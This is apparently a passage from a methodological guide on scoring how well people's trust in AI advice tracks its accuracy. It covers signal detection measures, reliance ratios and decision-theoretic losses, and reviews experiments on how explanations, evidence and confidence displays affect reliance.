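| What a comparison group answers without the solver | Shows how often people would have given the same answer anyway, and whether the solver helps |
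| How likely people think each output is to be right, from 0 to 100 | Separates a confident acceptance from a doubtful one, in units that the experimenter can compare with the truth |
| How many of the solver's next 100 outputs people expect to be right | Records trust in the solver as a whole, in the same units as its quality |
| A validated questionnaire at the end, with any distrust items scored separately | Records people's general attitude and allows comparison with other studies |
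| Time spent on each output, and any checks | Helps to show whether people looked before they accepted |

For route plans, the two estimates could instead be of how much longer a plan is than the best one. If the experimenter needs to know whose answers the solver changed, some participants should also answer before they see its output.

Participants should decide what to do with an output before they rate it, so that the rating can't influence that decision, though it could still influence the next one. Marcoccia and her co-authors suspected that asking for confidence after every question had encouraged people to guess. An experimenter can test for this by leaving the rating out for a random half of the participants.

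## Scoring how well trust tracks quality

Suppose a fact-checking program labels 100 claims true or false and gets 70 right. Three groups of users, each in a different interaction mode, accept or reject every label. Rejecting a label means choosing the opposite one, so a user who rejects a wrong label gets the right answer. The invented counts below describe a typical user in each group.

| | Mode A | Mode B | Mode C |
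|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted (of 70) | 63 | 56 | 49 |
| Wrong labels accepted (of 30) | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| All labels accepted (of 100) | 84 | 65 | 70 |

### Errors and correct decisions

Mode C's users accept 70 labels in 100, which is exactly the program's accuracy, but they accept 70% of the right labels and 70% of the wrong ones, so they can't tell them apart at all. To see this, the experimenter has to count right and wrong outputs separately:

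over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

correct decisions = right outputs accepted + wrong outputs rejected

| | Mode A | Mode B | Mode C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Under-reliance rate | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 77 | 58 |

Neither error rate is very useful alone. A and C score equally badly on over-reliance, A scores best on under-reliance, and a user who rejected everything would have an over-reliance rate of zero.

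The number of correct decisions reflects both errors, and 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report this score or something close to it, usually as "accuracy". It should be compared with the score of a user who accepts every label without reading it, which would be 70 correct decisions. After examining 100 labels, mode A's users made only two more correct decisions than that, and mode C's users made fewer. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use a similar figure when designing tests of how well job candidates work with AI. Their "AI floor" is the success rate of a candidate who uses the strategy that takes the least effort, such as submitting the AI's own output.

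Split accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct, calculated separately for cases where the solver was right and cases where it was wrong. It is 90% and 30% for mode A, and 80% and 70% for mode B. With accept-or-reject decisions, these figures only restate the two error rates, but researchers can also calculate them when people type their own answers instead of accepting or rejecting the solver's, as in many studies of human oversight. A low score where the solver was wrong may only mean that those cases were hard, so the experimenter should compare it with the score of people who answered the same cases without the solver.

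Split accuracy also shows how far a result depends on the solver's quality. If p is the share of outputs that are right,

overall accuracy = p × accuracy when the solver is right + (1 − p) × accuracy when it is wrong

With p at 70%, mode B scores 77 and mode A scores 72. If the program were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong labels at the same rates as before, mode A would score 84 and mode B 79. The two modes would tie at 80%. An experimenter who reports only the overall score has therefore compared the modes at just one level of solver accuracy, and the ranking may reverse with the solver's next version.

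### Sensitivity and readiness to accept

Users of mode A accept more correct labels than users of mode B, but also more wrong ones. They might be worse at telling correct labels from wrong ones, or they might just be more willing to accept any label. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener could tell a faint tone from silence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes its spread to lie detection, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts.

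Applied to the fact-checker, the theory assumes that each label strikes the user as more or less plausible. Right labels seem more plausible on average, but the two kinds overlap. The user accepts a label when its plausibility passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average right label and the average wrong one, in standard deviations. The other score, c, measures where the threshold lies. If H is the share of right outputs that a user accepts and F the share of wrong ones,

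d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It gives 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 0.52 for 70%. Mode A's users therefore have a d′ of 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76 and a c of −(1.28 + 0.52)/2 = −0.90.

| | Mode A | Mode B | Mode C |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ (sensitivity) | 0.76 | 1.37 | 0 |
| c (threshold for accepting) | −0.90 | −0.16 | −0.52 |

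A d′ of 0 means a user can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A negative c means the user is generally inclined to accept answers, and a positive c means the user is reluctant to. Researchers who ask people to find errors may count a spotted error as the hit, which reverses the sign of c, so readers need to check each study's convention.

Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the difference between H and F mixes sensitivity with the threshold, and so does the share of correct decisions. Subtracting F from H here gives gaps of 20, 50 and 0 percentage points. A user with mode B's sensitivity and mode A's threshold would accept 94% of right labels and 59% of wrong ones. That gap is only 36 points, although the user tells right labels from wrong ones exactly as well as mode B's users do.

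The best threshold is not usually zero. When most outputs are right, users gain by leaning towards acceptance. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the threshold that produces most correct decisions is

best c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

With p at 70%, the best value for mode B's users is −0.62. Moving there from their current −0.16 would raise their correct decisions from 77 to 79 in 100. The best value for mode A's users is −1.12, but moving there from −0.90 would gain them less than one correct decision in 100. Warning mode A's users to be more careful would make them do worse, because they already accept labels slightly less readily than they should, given how poorly they can tell right ones from wrong ones. They need help telling the two apart.

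Factory inspection shows why the distinction matters. Inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, this usually happens because the inspectors' threshold for reporting a fault has moved, and the remedies based on that finding would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at seeing faults.

The theory assumes that plausibility follows a normal curve for both good and poor output, and that the two curves are equally wide. If either assumption is false, d′ will change with the threshold even when people's ability stays the same. Accept-or-reject decisions can't test these assumptions, and Stanislaw and Todorov particularly doubt that the widths are equal.

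If people rate how likely each output is to be right, the experimenter can calculate the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) for every possible cut-off and plot one against the other. The area under this curve, known as the ROC area, is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. Suppose a user rates three right outputs 90, 70 and 60 and two wrong ones 80 and 40. The right output has the higher rating in four of the six possible pairs, so the area is 0.67.

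The area depends only on the order of the ratings. Lowering every rating by 20 points would leave it unchanged, so the experimenter should also report the average rating minus the percentage of outputs that were right. This user's ratings average 68, and 60% of the labels were right, so the user's trust is 8 points too high on average.

#### When people accept everything or nothing

The formula for d′ gives no finite value if someone accepts all the right outputs or none of the wrong ones, because z is infinite for proportions of 0 and 1. This happens often when each person sees few outputs. The usual remedy, the log-linear rule, is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts (right accepted, right rejected, wrong accepted, wrong rejected). Suppose a user sees 14 right outputs and 6 wrong ones, and accepts all the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones. The corrected rates are 14.5/15 and 2.5/7, or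 97% and 36%, and d′ is 2.20.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the log-linear rule with an alternative that changes only the extreme proportions, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of outputs behind the proportion. Hautus simulated thousands of experiments with a known true d′. The log-linear rule was usually less biased, and when it erred it always made d′ too low, whereas the alternative could err in either direction. Researchers who use the log-linear rule should apply it to every participant, including those without extreme rates.

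Both rules worked badly for people who say yes to nearly everything. With a true d′ of 1, 100 trials and a false-alarm rate of 95%, the alternative rule gave an average estimate of 0.56. Many people accept most of what an AI tells them, so this is a danger for experiments on trust. A mode that pushed acceptance close to 100% could appear to reduce sensitivity even if the correction caused much of the drop. Showing each person more outputs helps. Hautus also recommends collecting ratings, which reduce the need for corrections.

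Adding up everyone's counts before calculating d′ avoids most extreme rates, but it can understate how well each person tells right outputs from wrong ones. For example, two users might both have a d′ of 1.37, with one very ready to accept outputs (c of −0.90) and the other equally reluctant (c of 0.90). Their combined acceptance rates are 68% for right outputs and 32% for wrong ones, which gives a d′ of only 0.93.

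### Ratios that need a first answer

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced the appropriateness view of reliance, which counts only cases where a person's first answer and the AI's advice disagree. They propose two ratios:

relative AI reliance = cases where a person drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one / all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

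relative self-reliance = cases where a person keeps a right answer against the AI's wrong one / all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Suppose the users in modes A and B label each claim before they see the program's label, and they also get 70 right. They and the program are both right on 46 claims and both wrong on 6. They disagree on the other 48, half of which the program gets right. When they agree with the program, they keep their answer. These assumptions give the same final counts as before.

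| | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the program's right label (of 24) | 17 | 10 |
| Kept their own right label (of 24) | 9 | 21 |
| Relative AI reliance | 71% | 42% |
| Relative self-reliance | 38% | 88% |

Each mode does better on one of the two ratios. Mode A's users correct 17 of their own mistakes but give up 15 right answers, a net gain of 2. Mode B's users correct only 10 mistakes but give up just 3 right answers, a net gain of 7. Accuracy with initial disagreement combines the ratios into a single figure, the share of disagreements that end in a right answer. It is 54% for mode A and 65% for mode B. Five of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review report it.

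Real experiments produce the same conflict. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance than people whose explanations showed only which features mattered, and lower relative self-reliance than people who got no explanation. Both differences are very uncertain, with plausible values from about 1 percentage point or less to 25 or more. The ratios would move this way if examples simply made people more willing to follow the AI, so the pattern is not evidence that examples helped anyone judge the advice.

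Signal detection can check for this, because relative AI reliance is a hit rate and 100% minus relative self-reliance is a false-alarm rate. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) calculate d′ and c from disagreements alone when comparing taking AI advice with combining independent judgements. Doing the same for the fact-checker gives a considerably different result.

| | d′, all labels | d′, disagreements | c, all labels | c, disagreements |
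|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode A | 0.76 | 0.23 | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Mode B | 1.37 | 0.94 | −0.16 | 0.68 |

Most of mode A's sensitivity disappears when only disagreements are scored. Its users accepted many right labels because they already agreed with them, and when they disagreed with the program, they could barely tell whether it was right. Mode B's users seem slightly inclined to accept labels overall but are clearly reluctant to change their minds. Both sets of scores are correct. The scores for all labels measure how well people and the program do together, including what people already know, while the scores for disagreements measure how people respond to being contradicted.

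The main drawback of the ratios is that few cases count towards them. Schemmer and colleagues showed each participant 16 hotel reviews and an AI that was right about eight of them. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone, regardless of whether the AI is right, would have an average of 2.4 cases that count towards relative AI reliance and 5.6 towards relative self-reliance. That is too few to score one person, but data from 200 people can give a useful estimate.

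Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate, whatever the two ratios are, when the person and AI together do better than either would alone. Modes A and B both pass, since 72 and 77 are more than 70.

### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

All these scores count an accepted wrong answer as a mistake, even if the person had good reason to accept it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this leads to contradictions. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they appear to rely on it too little. Yet researchers who count errors in such experiments often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people rely on it too much.

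Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer. This decision-maker knows how often each is right in cases of that kind and follows whichever is more likely to be right. The comparison uses four scores:

- The **baseline** is the result of always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is better on average.
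- The **benchmark** is the ideal decision-maker's result when free to choose case by case.
- The **constrained benchmark** is the ideal decision-maker's result when required to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real users did. Guo and colleagues call it the mis-reliant rational benchmark.
- The **actual score** is what the users achieved.

The difference between the benchmark and the actual score has two parts:

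reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Dividing each loss by the difference between the baseline and the benchmark expresses it as a share of what people could have gained by combining their own answers with the AI's.

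For the fact-checker, suppose that 24 of the 48 disagreements concern statistics, where the program is right in 21, and 24 concern local events, where it is right in only 3. The ideal decision-maker follows the program on statistics and the user on local events, and gets 42 of the 48 right. Adding the 46 claims that both had right brings the benchmark to 88. The baseline is 70, because the program and the users each get 70 right alone.

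Mode A's users followed the program in 32 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow the program 32 times would do so on all 24 claims about statistics (21 right) and on 8 about local events (1 right), and would follow the user on the other 16 local-event claims (14 right). That gives 36 right answers, so the constrained benchmark is 46 + 36 = 82. Mode B's users followed the program in only 13 disagreements, and the same method gives a benchmark of 79.75.

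| | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 88 | 88 |
| Constrained benchmark | 82 | 79.75 |
| Actual score | 72 | 77 |
| Reliance loss | 6/18 = 0.33 | 8.25/18 = 0.46 |
| Discrimination loss | 10/18 = 0.56 | 2.75/18 = 0.15 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the program in 24 disagreements, so by this measure mode A's users rely on it too much and mode B's too little. Mode B's users choose well when they follow it, and encouraging them to follow it more often could recover much of what they lose. Mode A's users lose more by following it in the wrong cases than by following it too often, so general advice about how far to trust it would not fix most of their problem.

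Guo and colleagues found the second pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal's team had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance far more, and explanations did not clearly reduce either loss.

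In a reanalysis of another experiment, on deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Even an ideal decision-maker could have gained almost nothing from the participants' own answers. Researchers should check the gap between the benchmark and the baseline before they run a study, because both losses are also divided by that gap, which makes them very large and unstable when it is close to zero.

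Setting the benchmark is the hard part of the method. In the worked example, the ideal decision-maker could sort claims only by topic. Real cases are often unique, as hotel reviews are, so the data contain no matching cases for estimating how often the AI is right. If the experimenter treats each case as its own category, the ideal decision-maker knows every answer in advance. The fact-checker's benchmark would then rise from 88 to 94, and mode B's discrimination loss from 0.15 to 0.25, because people would be blamed for missing clues that nobody could have seen. Guo and colleagues use this higher benchmark for their main results. They then repeat the analysis with a lower benchmark, set by grouping similar cases together, and reach the same conclusions. An experimenter who gets different conclusions from the two versions should not rely on either.

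The method also assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's, so it suits labels and multiple-choice questions but not a route plan that a dispatcher edits into a third version. Guo and colleagues admit that the two losses are hard to treat separately, since a change that reduces one will probably affect the other.

### Scores for whole solvers

When people rate solvers instead of single outputs, the simplest score is the trust gap between the good solver and the poor one. To compare two modes, the experimenter subtracts one gap from the other:

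mode-by-quality interaction = (good − poor in the new mode) − (good − poor in the old mode)

In the invented ratings, mode X raised trust in both solvers equally, so its interaction is 0. Mode Y widened the gap in trust between the solvers from 0.5 to 1.8 points, an interaction of 1.3. Liu and colleagues' progress display had a negative interaction because it raised trust only in the poor solver.

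A few people with strong opinions can create an average gap between the ratings of a good and a poor solver, so the experimenter should also report the share of people who rank the two correctly.

| | Mode P | Mode Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 4 people put the good solver 5 points higher, 6 put it 1 point lower | 9 people put the good solver 1 point higher, 1 ties |
| Trust gap | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Correct rankings | 40% | 90% |

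Mode P has the larger gap, but a firm that let one of these ten people choose its software would be much better off with mode Q. Ties should be counted separately, because someone who can't decide between two solvers is less likely to do harm than someone who confidently prefers the worse one. Three solvers make three pairs, so a person who puts the good solver first but swaps the other two gets two of the three pairs right.

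If people estimate how many outputs in 100 will be right, the experimenter can also divide the difference between their estimates for two solvers by the true difference in quality. A ratio of 1 is ideal, 0 means that people see no difference, and more than 1 means that they exaggerate it. Ana, who expected 70 good plans from both routing programs, would score 0. Ben would score 1 even though both of his estimates were 30 points too low, so the experimenter should also report the average error.

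### Choosing a score

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that researchers studying AI advice often confuse how people rely on AI with how good their decisions are. Experimenters can avoid this more easily if they first choose which of the two to study.

| Question | Score | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Do people end up with more right answers? | Correct decisions, compared with accepting everything and with working alone | Ground truth and a comparison group |
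| Which error do they make? | Over- and under-reliance rates, or split accuracy | Right and wrong outputs |
| Can they tell right outputs from wrong ones? | d′, or ROC area | Enough of both kinds, or ratings |
| How readily do they accept? | c | The same counts as d′ |
| Is their trust too high or too low? | Average estimate minus true quality | Estimates in the same units as quality |
| Do they change their minds when they should? | Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | A first answer |
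| Would it help more to change how often they follow the solver, or when? | Reliance loss and discrimination loss | A first answer and a benchmark |
| Can they tell good solvers from poor ones? | Trust gap and share of correct rankings | At least two solvers |
| Does a mode help them do so? | Mode-by-quality interaction | Two solvers in each of two modes |

Two of these scores can rank the modes differently. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from an AI that was correct on 75% of them. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw the verdicts it reached from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Half of each group saw written explanations.

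| | Correct decisions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 61.8% | 68% | 56% | 0.30 |
| With separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 64% | 0.24 |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 66.9% | 77% | 65% | 0.38 |

The d′ column is calculated here from the published rates. Adding the separate verdicts slightly raised correct decisions and slightly lowered sensitivity (d′), but both changes are small enough to be chance. The evidence that people accepted more advice is stronger. Across all four groups, the separate verdicts raised acceptance of right advice from 70% to 75% and of wrong advice from 58% to 64%.

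The display with both additions has the best score in both columns, but most of its five-point lead in correct decisions also comes from people accepting advice more often. If the AI had been right only half the time, and people had accepted right and wrong advice as often as they did in the experiment, the lead would have been less than one point. Everyone would have done better by accepting all the advice unread, which would have made 75% of decisions correct.

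## Choosing what to show beside the answer

A solver's answer can come with an explanation, a confidence score, evidence or a statement of the solver's limits. Any of these may change how much people trust the answer, but it can help them judge the answer only if it tends to look different when the answer is wrong.

Suppose a fact-checking program labels 70% of claims correctly and writes convincing explanations for 90% of its right labels and 85% of its wrong ones. A convincing explanation then raises the chance that the label is right from 70% to only 71%. Now suppose the program shows quotations instead, and they support 80% of the right labels and 30% of the wrong ones. A supporting quotation raises the chance to 86%, and one that doesn't support the label lowers it to 40%.

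| Shown to the user | How it could look different when the answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | It usually doesn't: the word "accurate" reads the same either way |
| Explanation | It contains a step that the user can see is false |
| Confidence score | It is lower |
| Quoted evidence | It contradicts the answer or has little to do with it |
| Statement of limits | It describes a weakness that applies to this case |

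Explanations often don't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. The advice improved people's accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. Language models have since made it easy to attach a fluent explanation to any answer, and newer experiments compare such explanations with other things a designer could show.

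### Ten versions of a fact-checking assistant

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of a fact-checker's output to show. Participants judged whether single sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate, and could search the web themselves. The ground truth for each sentence was the majority label from three trained raters.

The AI assistant, which the team built at Google DeepMind, split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out short quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. A program checked that the quotations matched the search results word for word. The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence. They used its most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid runs that gave that verdict as its confidence.

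Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and people working alone 75.1%, so most people would have done better to copy it. The researchers therefore concentrated on 280 sentences for which its confidence was 62% or less. It was right on only 60.5% of these, which left room for people to improve on its answers.

They divided participants into ten groups of about 72. One group had no assistant, eight saw different combinations of the assistant's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and one saw a two-sided debate. The table shows how often people in three of the groups were right about the 280 sentences.

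| Display | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. Evidence helped people when the assistant was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped more when the assistant was right but did a lot of harm when it was wrong.

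Signal detection analysis shows the difference more clearly. Without the assistant, people's judgements distinguished its right verdicts from its wrong ones with a d′ of 0.85. Evidence raised d′ to 1.18, while reasoning and verdicts raised it only to 0.95. But reasoning and verdicts made people much more willing to agree, lowering c from −0.13 to −0.60, whereas evidence alone lowered it to −0.23.

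People also relied too much on the assistant when they saw its verdict and confidence without any reasoning. The verdict alone had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. Raw search results without selected quotations made no clear difference to accuracy (68.7%), so much of the benefit of evidence seems to come from picking out the relevant lines.

Evidence may have done no harm partly because it was often sound even when the verdict was wrong. The assistant could choose an unrepresentative quotation or draw the wrong conclusion from it, but it could not change the words. Jain and colleagues point out that they classified cases by the final verdict and did not check whether the evidence was also wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how people cope with misleading evidence. Si and colleagues also found in 2023 that showing people retrieved text avoided over-reliance in fact-checking.

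The overall advantage of evidence is also less certain than the table suggests. The comparison with no assistant gave a p-value of 0.023, but it was one of nine such comparisons, and evidence was not clearly better than most of the other displays.

The harm from showing verdicts and reasoning is better established. It persisted even though the screen warned people in several places that the assistant could be wrong. In a separate test, the researchers offered a bonus equal to the hourly wage for getting at least 80% of ratings right. People who saw reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on the cases the assistant got wrong than people who worked alone for the same bonus. This counts against the idea that people follow wrong advice mainly to save effort, although they may have believed following it was the best way to earn the bonus.

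If the rates in the table held for other sentences, reasoning with verdicts would beat evidence once the assistant's accuracy rose to about 74%. Above about 76%, people would do better still by copying every verdict. Showing someone the verdict and then asking for a judgement would therefore be best only between about 74% and 76%. The rates probably wouldn't hold exactly, since the 280 sentences were unusually hard.

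People in the debate group saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. They did not over-rely on the assistant, but they gained nothing when it was right. Their overall accuracy was 64.9%. Jain and his co-authors suspect that many people ignored the debate, which contained twice as much text as the next longest display. They also had not trained the model to argue both sides, so the result gives little evidence of how well a better debate could work.

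### When practice removes the benefit

The researchers later invited the same pool of people back. Without help, people judged 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. They had practised on this and similar tasks, but weaker raters may also have dropped out. Showing them evidence no longer made a clear difference, and showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence lowered their accuracy to 70.0%.

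This also weakens the paper's most prominent result. Jain and colleagues combined the assistant's verdicts on sentences where it was confident with people's majority verdicts on the rest. The combination was right 91.3% of the time when people had evidence and 89.3% when they did not, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. But many of the people with evidence had taken part before, while those without it were new. In the later wave, when both groups had practice, the figures were 90.5% and 90.3%, so sending the uncertain cases to people still helped, but showing them evidence added almost nothing.

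An experiment that lasts one session can therefore recommend a display that regular users don't need. A dispatcher who uses the same routing software every morning is more like the practised raters. Testing people again after a few weeks would show whether a display still helps them.

### Explanations that helped people find errors

Explanations did much better on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students ten of the test's reasoning questions. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly, and each group of 20 students saw ChatGPT-5's answers in a different form.

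| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when AI right | Chose the right answer when AI wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations helped students accept its right answers and correct its wrong ones. Students who saw the explanations were the only group to do better than the AI's own score of 60%, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected. Some may have noticed an error and then picked another wrong option, which counts as a failure on this measure.

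The evidence on errors is thinner than the evidence on overall accuracy. Each group made 80 judgements, all about the same four wrong answers. Students who saw the AI's explanations got 38 right, and students who saw only the answer got 22 right. With so few wrong answers, a clumsy explanation for one or two of them could have produced much of the difference. The paper also reports the same test result for error correction and overall accuracy, which suggests a copying mistake.

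The same team found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Twenty students who saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers and explanations corrected only 16.2% of its errors. This was the lowest figure among four displays, though the differences could be due to chance. In a smaller study, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence changed little after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

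The law-school questions may have been different because people could check the explanations on the spot. An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, in words, so a reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. Someone reading an explanation of a visual puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes. For the sentences in Jain's experiment, the relevant facts were elsewhere on the web, so people reading the assistant's reasoning had to look them up or trust its summary.

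The wording of the prompts may matter just as much. For the LSAT, the researchers asked the AI for a sentence or two about every option. For the puzzles, they asked it to explain the option it thought best, so the explanations contained only the case for that choice. The LSAT explanations may have worked because a student with a wrong answer could find evidence of the mistake in the comment on the right option.

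The weaker results for experts' explanations may fit this account. Cohen and her co-authors took these explanations from Bansal's experiment, where the explanations of correct options came from a test-preparation guide. Bansal's team wrote those for incorrect options in the same tone and at a similar length, which gave readers fewer clues for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks also differed in the AI model and in other ways, so they can't isolate the cause. An experimenter could test the effect of the prompts by giving all participants the same LSAT questions, then showing half of them a comment on every option and the other half a defence of the AI's choice.

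### Confidence scores

Like Ana's and Ben's estimates of the routing programs, an AI's confidence scores can be too high or too low overall (such as 80% for answers that are right 70% of the time), or no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, worked out how much the order matters. They measure it by the ROC area, which they calculate from the AI's confidence scores and not from people's ratings. Their ideal user knows what the scores mean and follows the AI only when it is more likely to be right than the user is. If the user is right with probability h alone and the AI is right with probability θ, the user's final accuracy is

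accuracy = h × [θ × Φ(r) + (1 − θ) × Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = [logit(h) − logit(θ)] / d − d/2

The first term covers cases where the user keeps their own answer, and the second covers right answers taken from the AI. d is the distance between the AI's average scores for right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations after a logit transformation. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and logit(x) is ln[x/(1 − x)].

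Li and Steyvers then tested the idea on 110 people. Participants watched coloured dots for three seconds, chose the most common of four colours, saw an AI's choice and its confidence, and could change their answer. They learned the correct colour after each of 100 rounds. The formula gives the ideal figures below for a user who is right 55% of the time without the AI, which was the participants' average.

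| AI's accuracy | ROC area of its confidence | Ideal user's final accuracy | Participants' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

Among the four AIs with the same accuracy, confidence that better separated right answers from wrong ones raised people's accuracy by up to 11 percentage points. An AI that was right only 55% of the time also helped people more than three AIs that were right 66% of the time, because people could tell which of its answers to ignore. However, the participants had ideal conditions for learning this. They saw the correct answer after every round, and few real systems have confidence with an ROC area of 0.99.

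In the law-school experiment, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so its confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. Students who saw the probabilities did no better than students who saw the answer alone. On the visual puzzles, a different model spread its probabilities more widely. Cohen and her co-authors tested a rule that accepted the model's answer whenever the probabilities of its top two options differed by more than 10 points, and otherwise kept the student's answer. The rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the students themselves, so the probabilities contained information that students failed to use.

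AI confidence that is too high or too low on average also does damage. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with an AI that was always 70% accurate. Its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

| AI's average confidence | How often people adopted its advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
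|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (about right) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Only about a quarter of people in the two miscalibrated groups recognised the miscalibration. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on its answers during practice. About three-quarters then recognised the miscalibration, but their results did not improve. In principle, they could have corrected the scores by adding or subtracting ten points, but instead they lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its scores, and rejected more good advice. Because the warning and the feedback came together, either could be responsible. Correcting the scores before anyone sees them is safer than asking users to do it.

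### Uncertainty about a word, a step or a whole answer

A language model's answer may contain a dozen claims, some much less reliable than others, and a single score for the whole answer hides those differences. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detail helps. They showed 192 people GPT-4o-mini's answers to eight hard medical questions. Half the answers were correct, and people could follow links in them or search the web before deciding whether to accept them.

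| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when AI right | Agreed when AI wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each step of the argument | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays clearly changed accuracy. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the AI by about six points, whether the AI was right or wrong. This may be because the highlights reflected the probability the model assigned to each word, not whether the statement was true. For example, a model can split its probability between two synonyms in a true sentence, yet assign a high probability to a false date.

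People left the page to check answers less often when they saw a score for each step. They clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the clear layout let people assess the answer without leaving the page. But the model had produced the scores itself and was often overconfident when wrong, so people were replacing an independent check with one that shared the model's mistakes. An experiment that recorded only accuracy would have missed this change in how people checked answers.

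### The length of an answer

A longer explanation gives readers more chances to spot a mistake, but also more text to skim. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. The professionals noticed wrong answers 54% of the time when the answers were medium-length, 25% when they were short and 31% when they were long.

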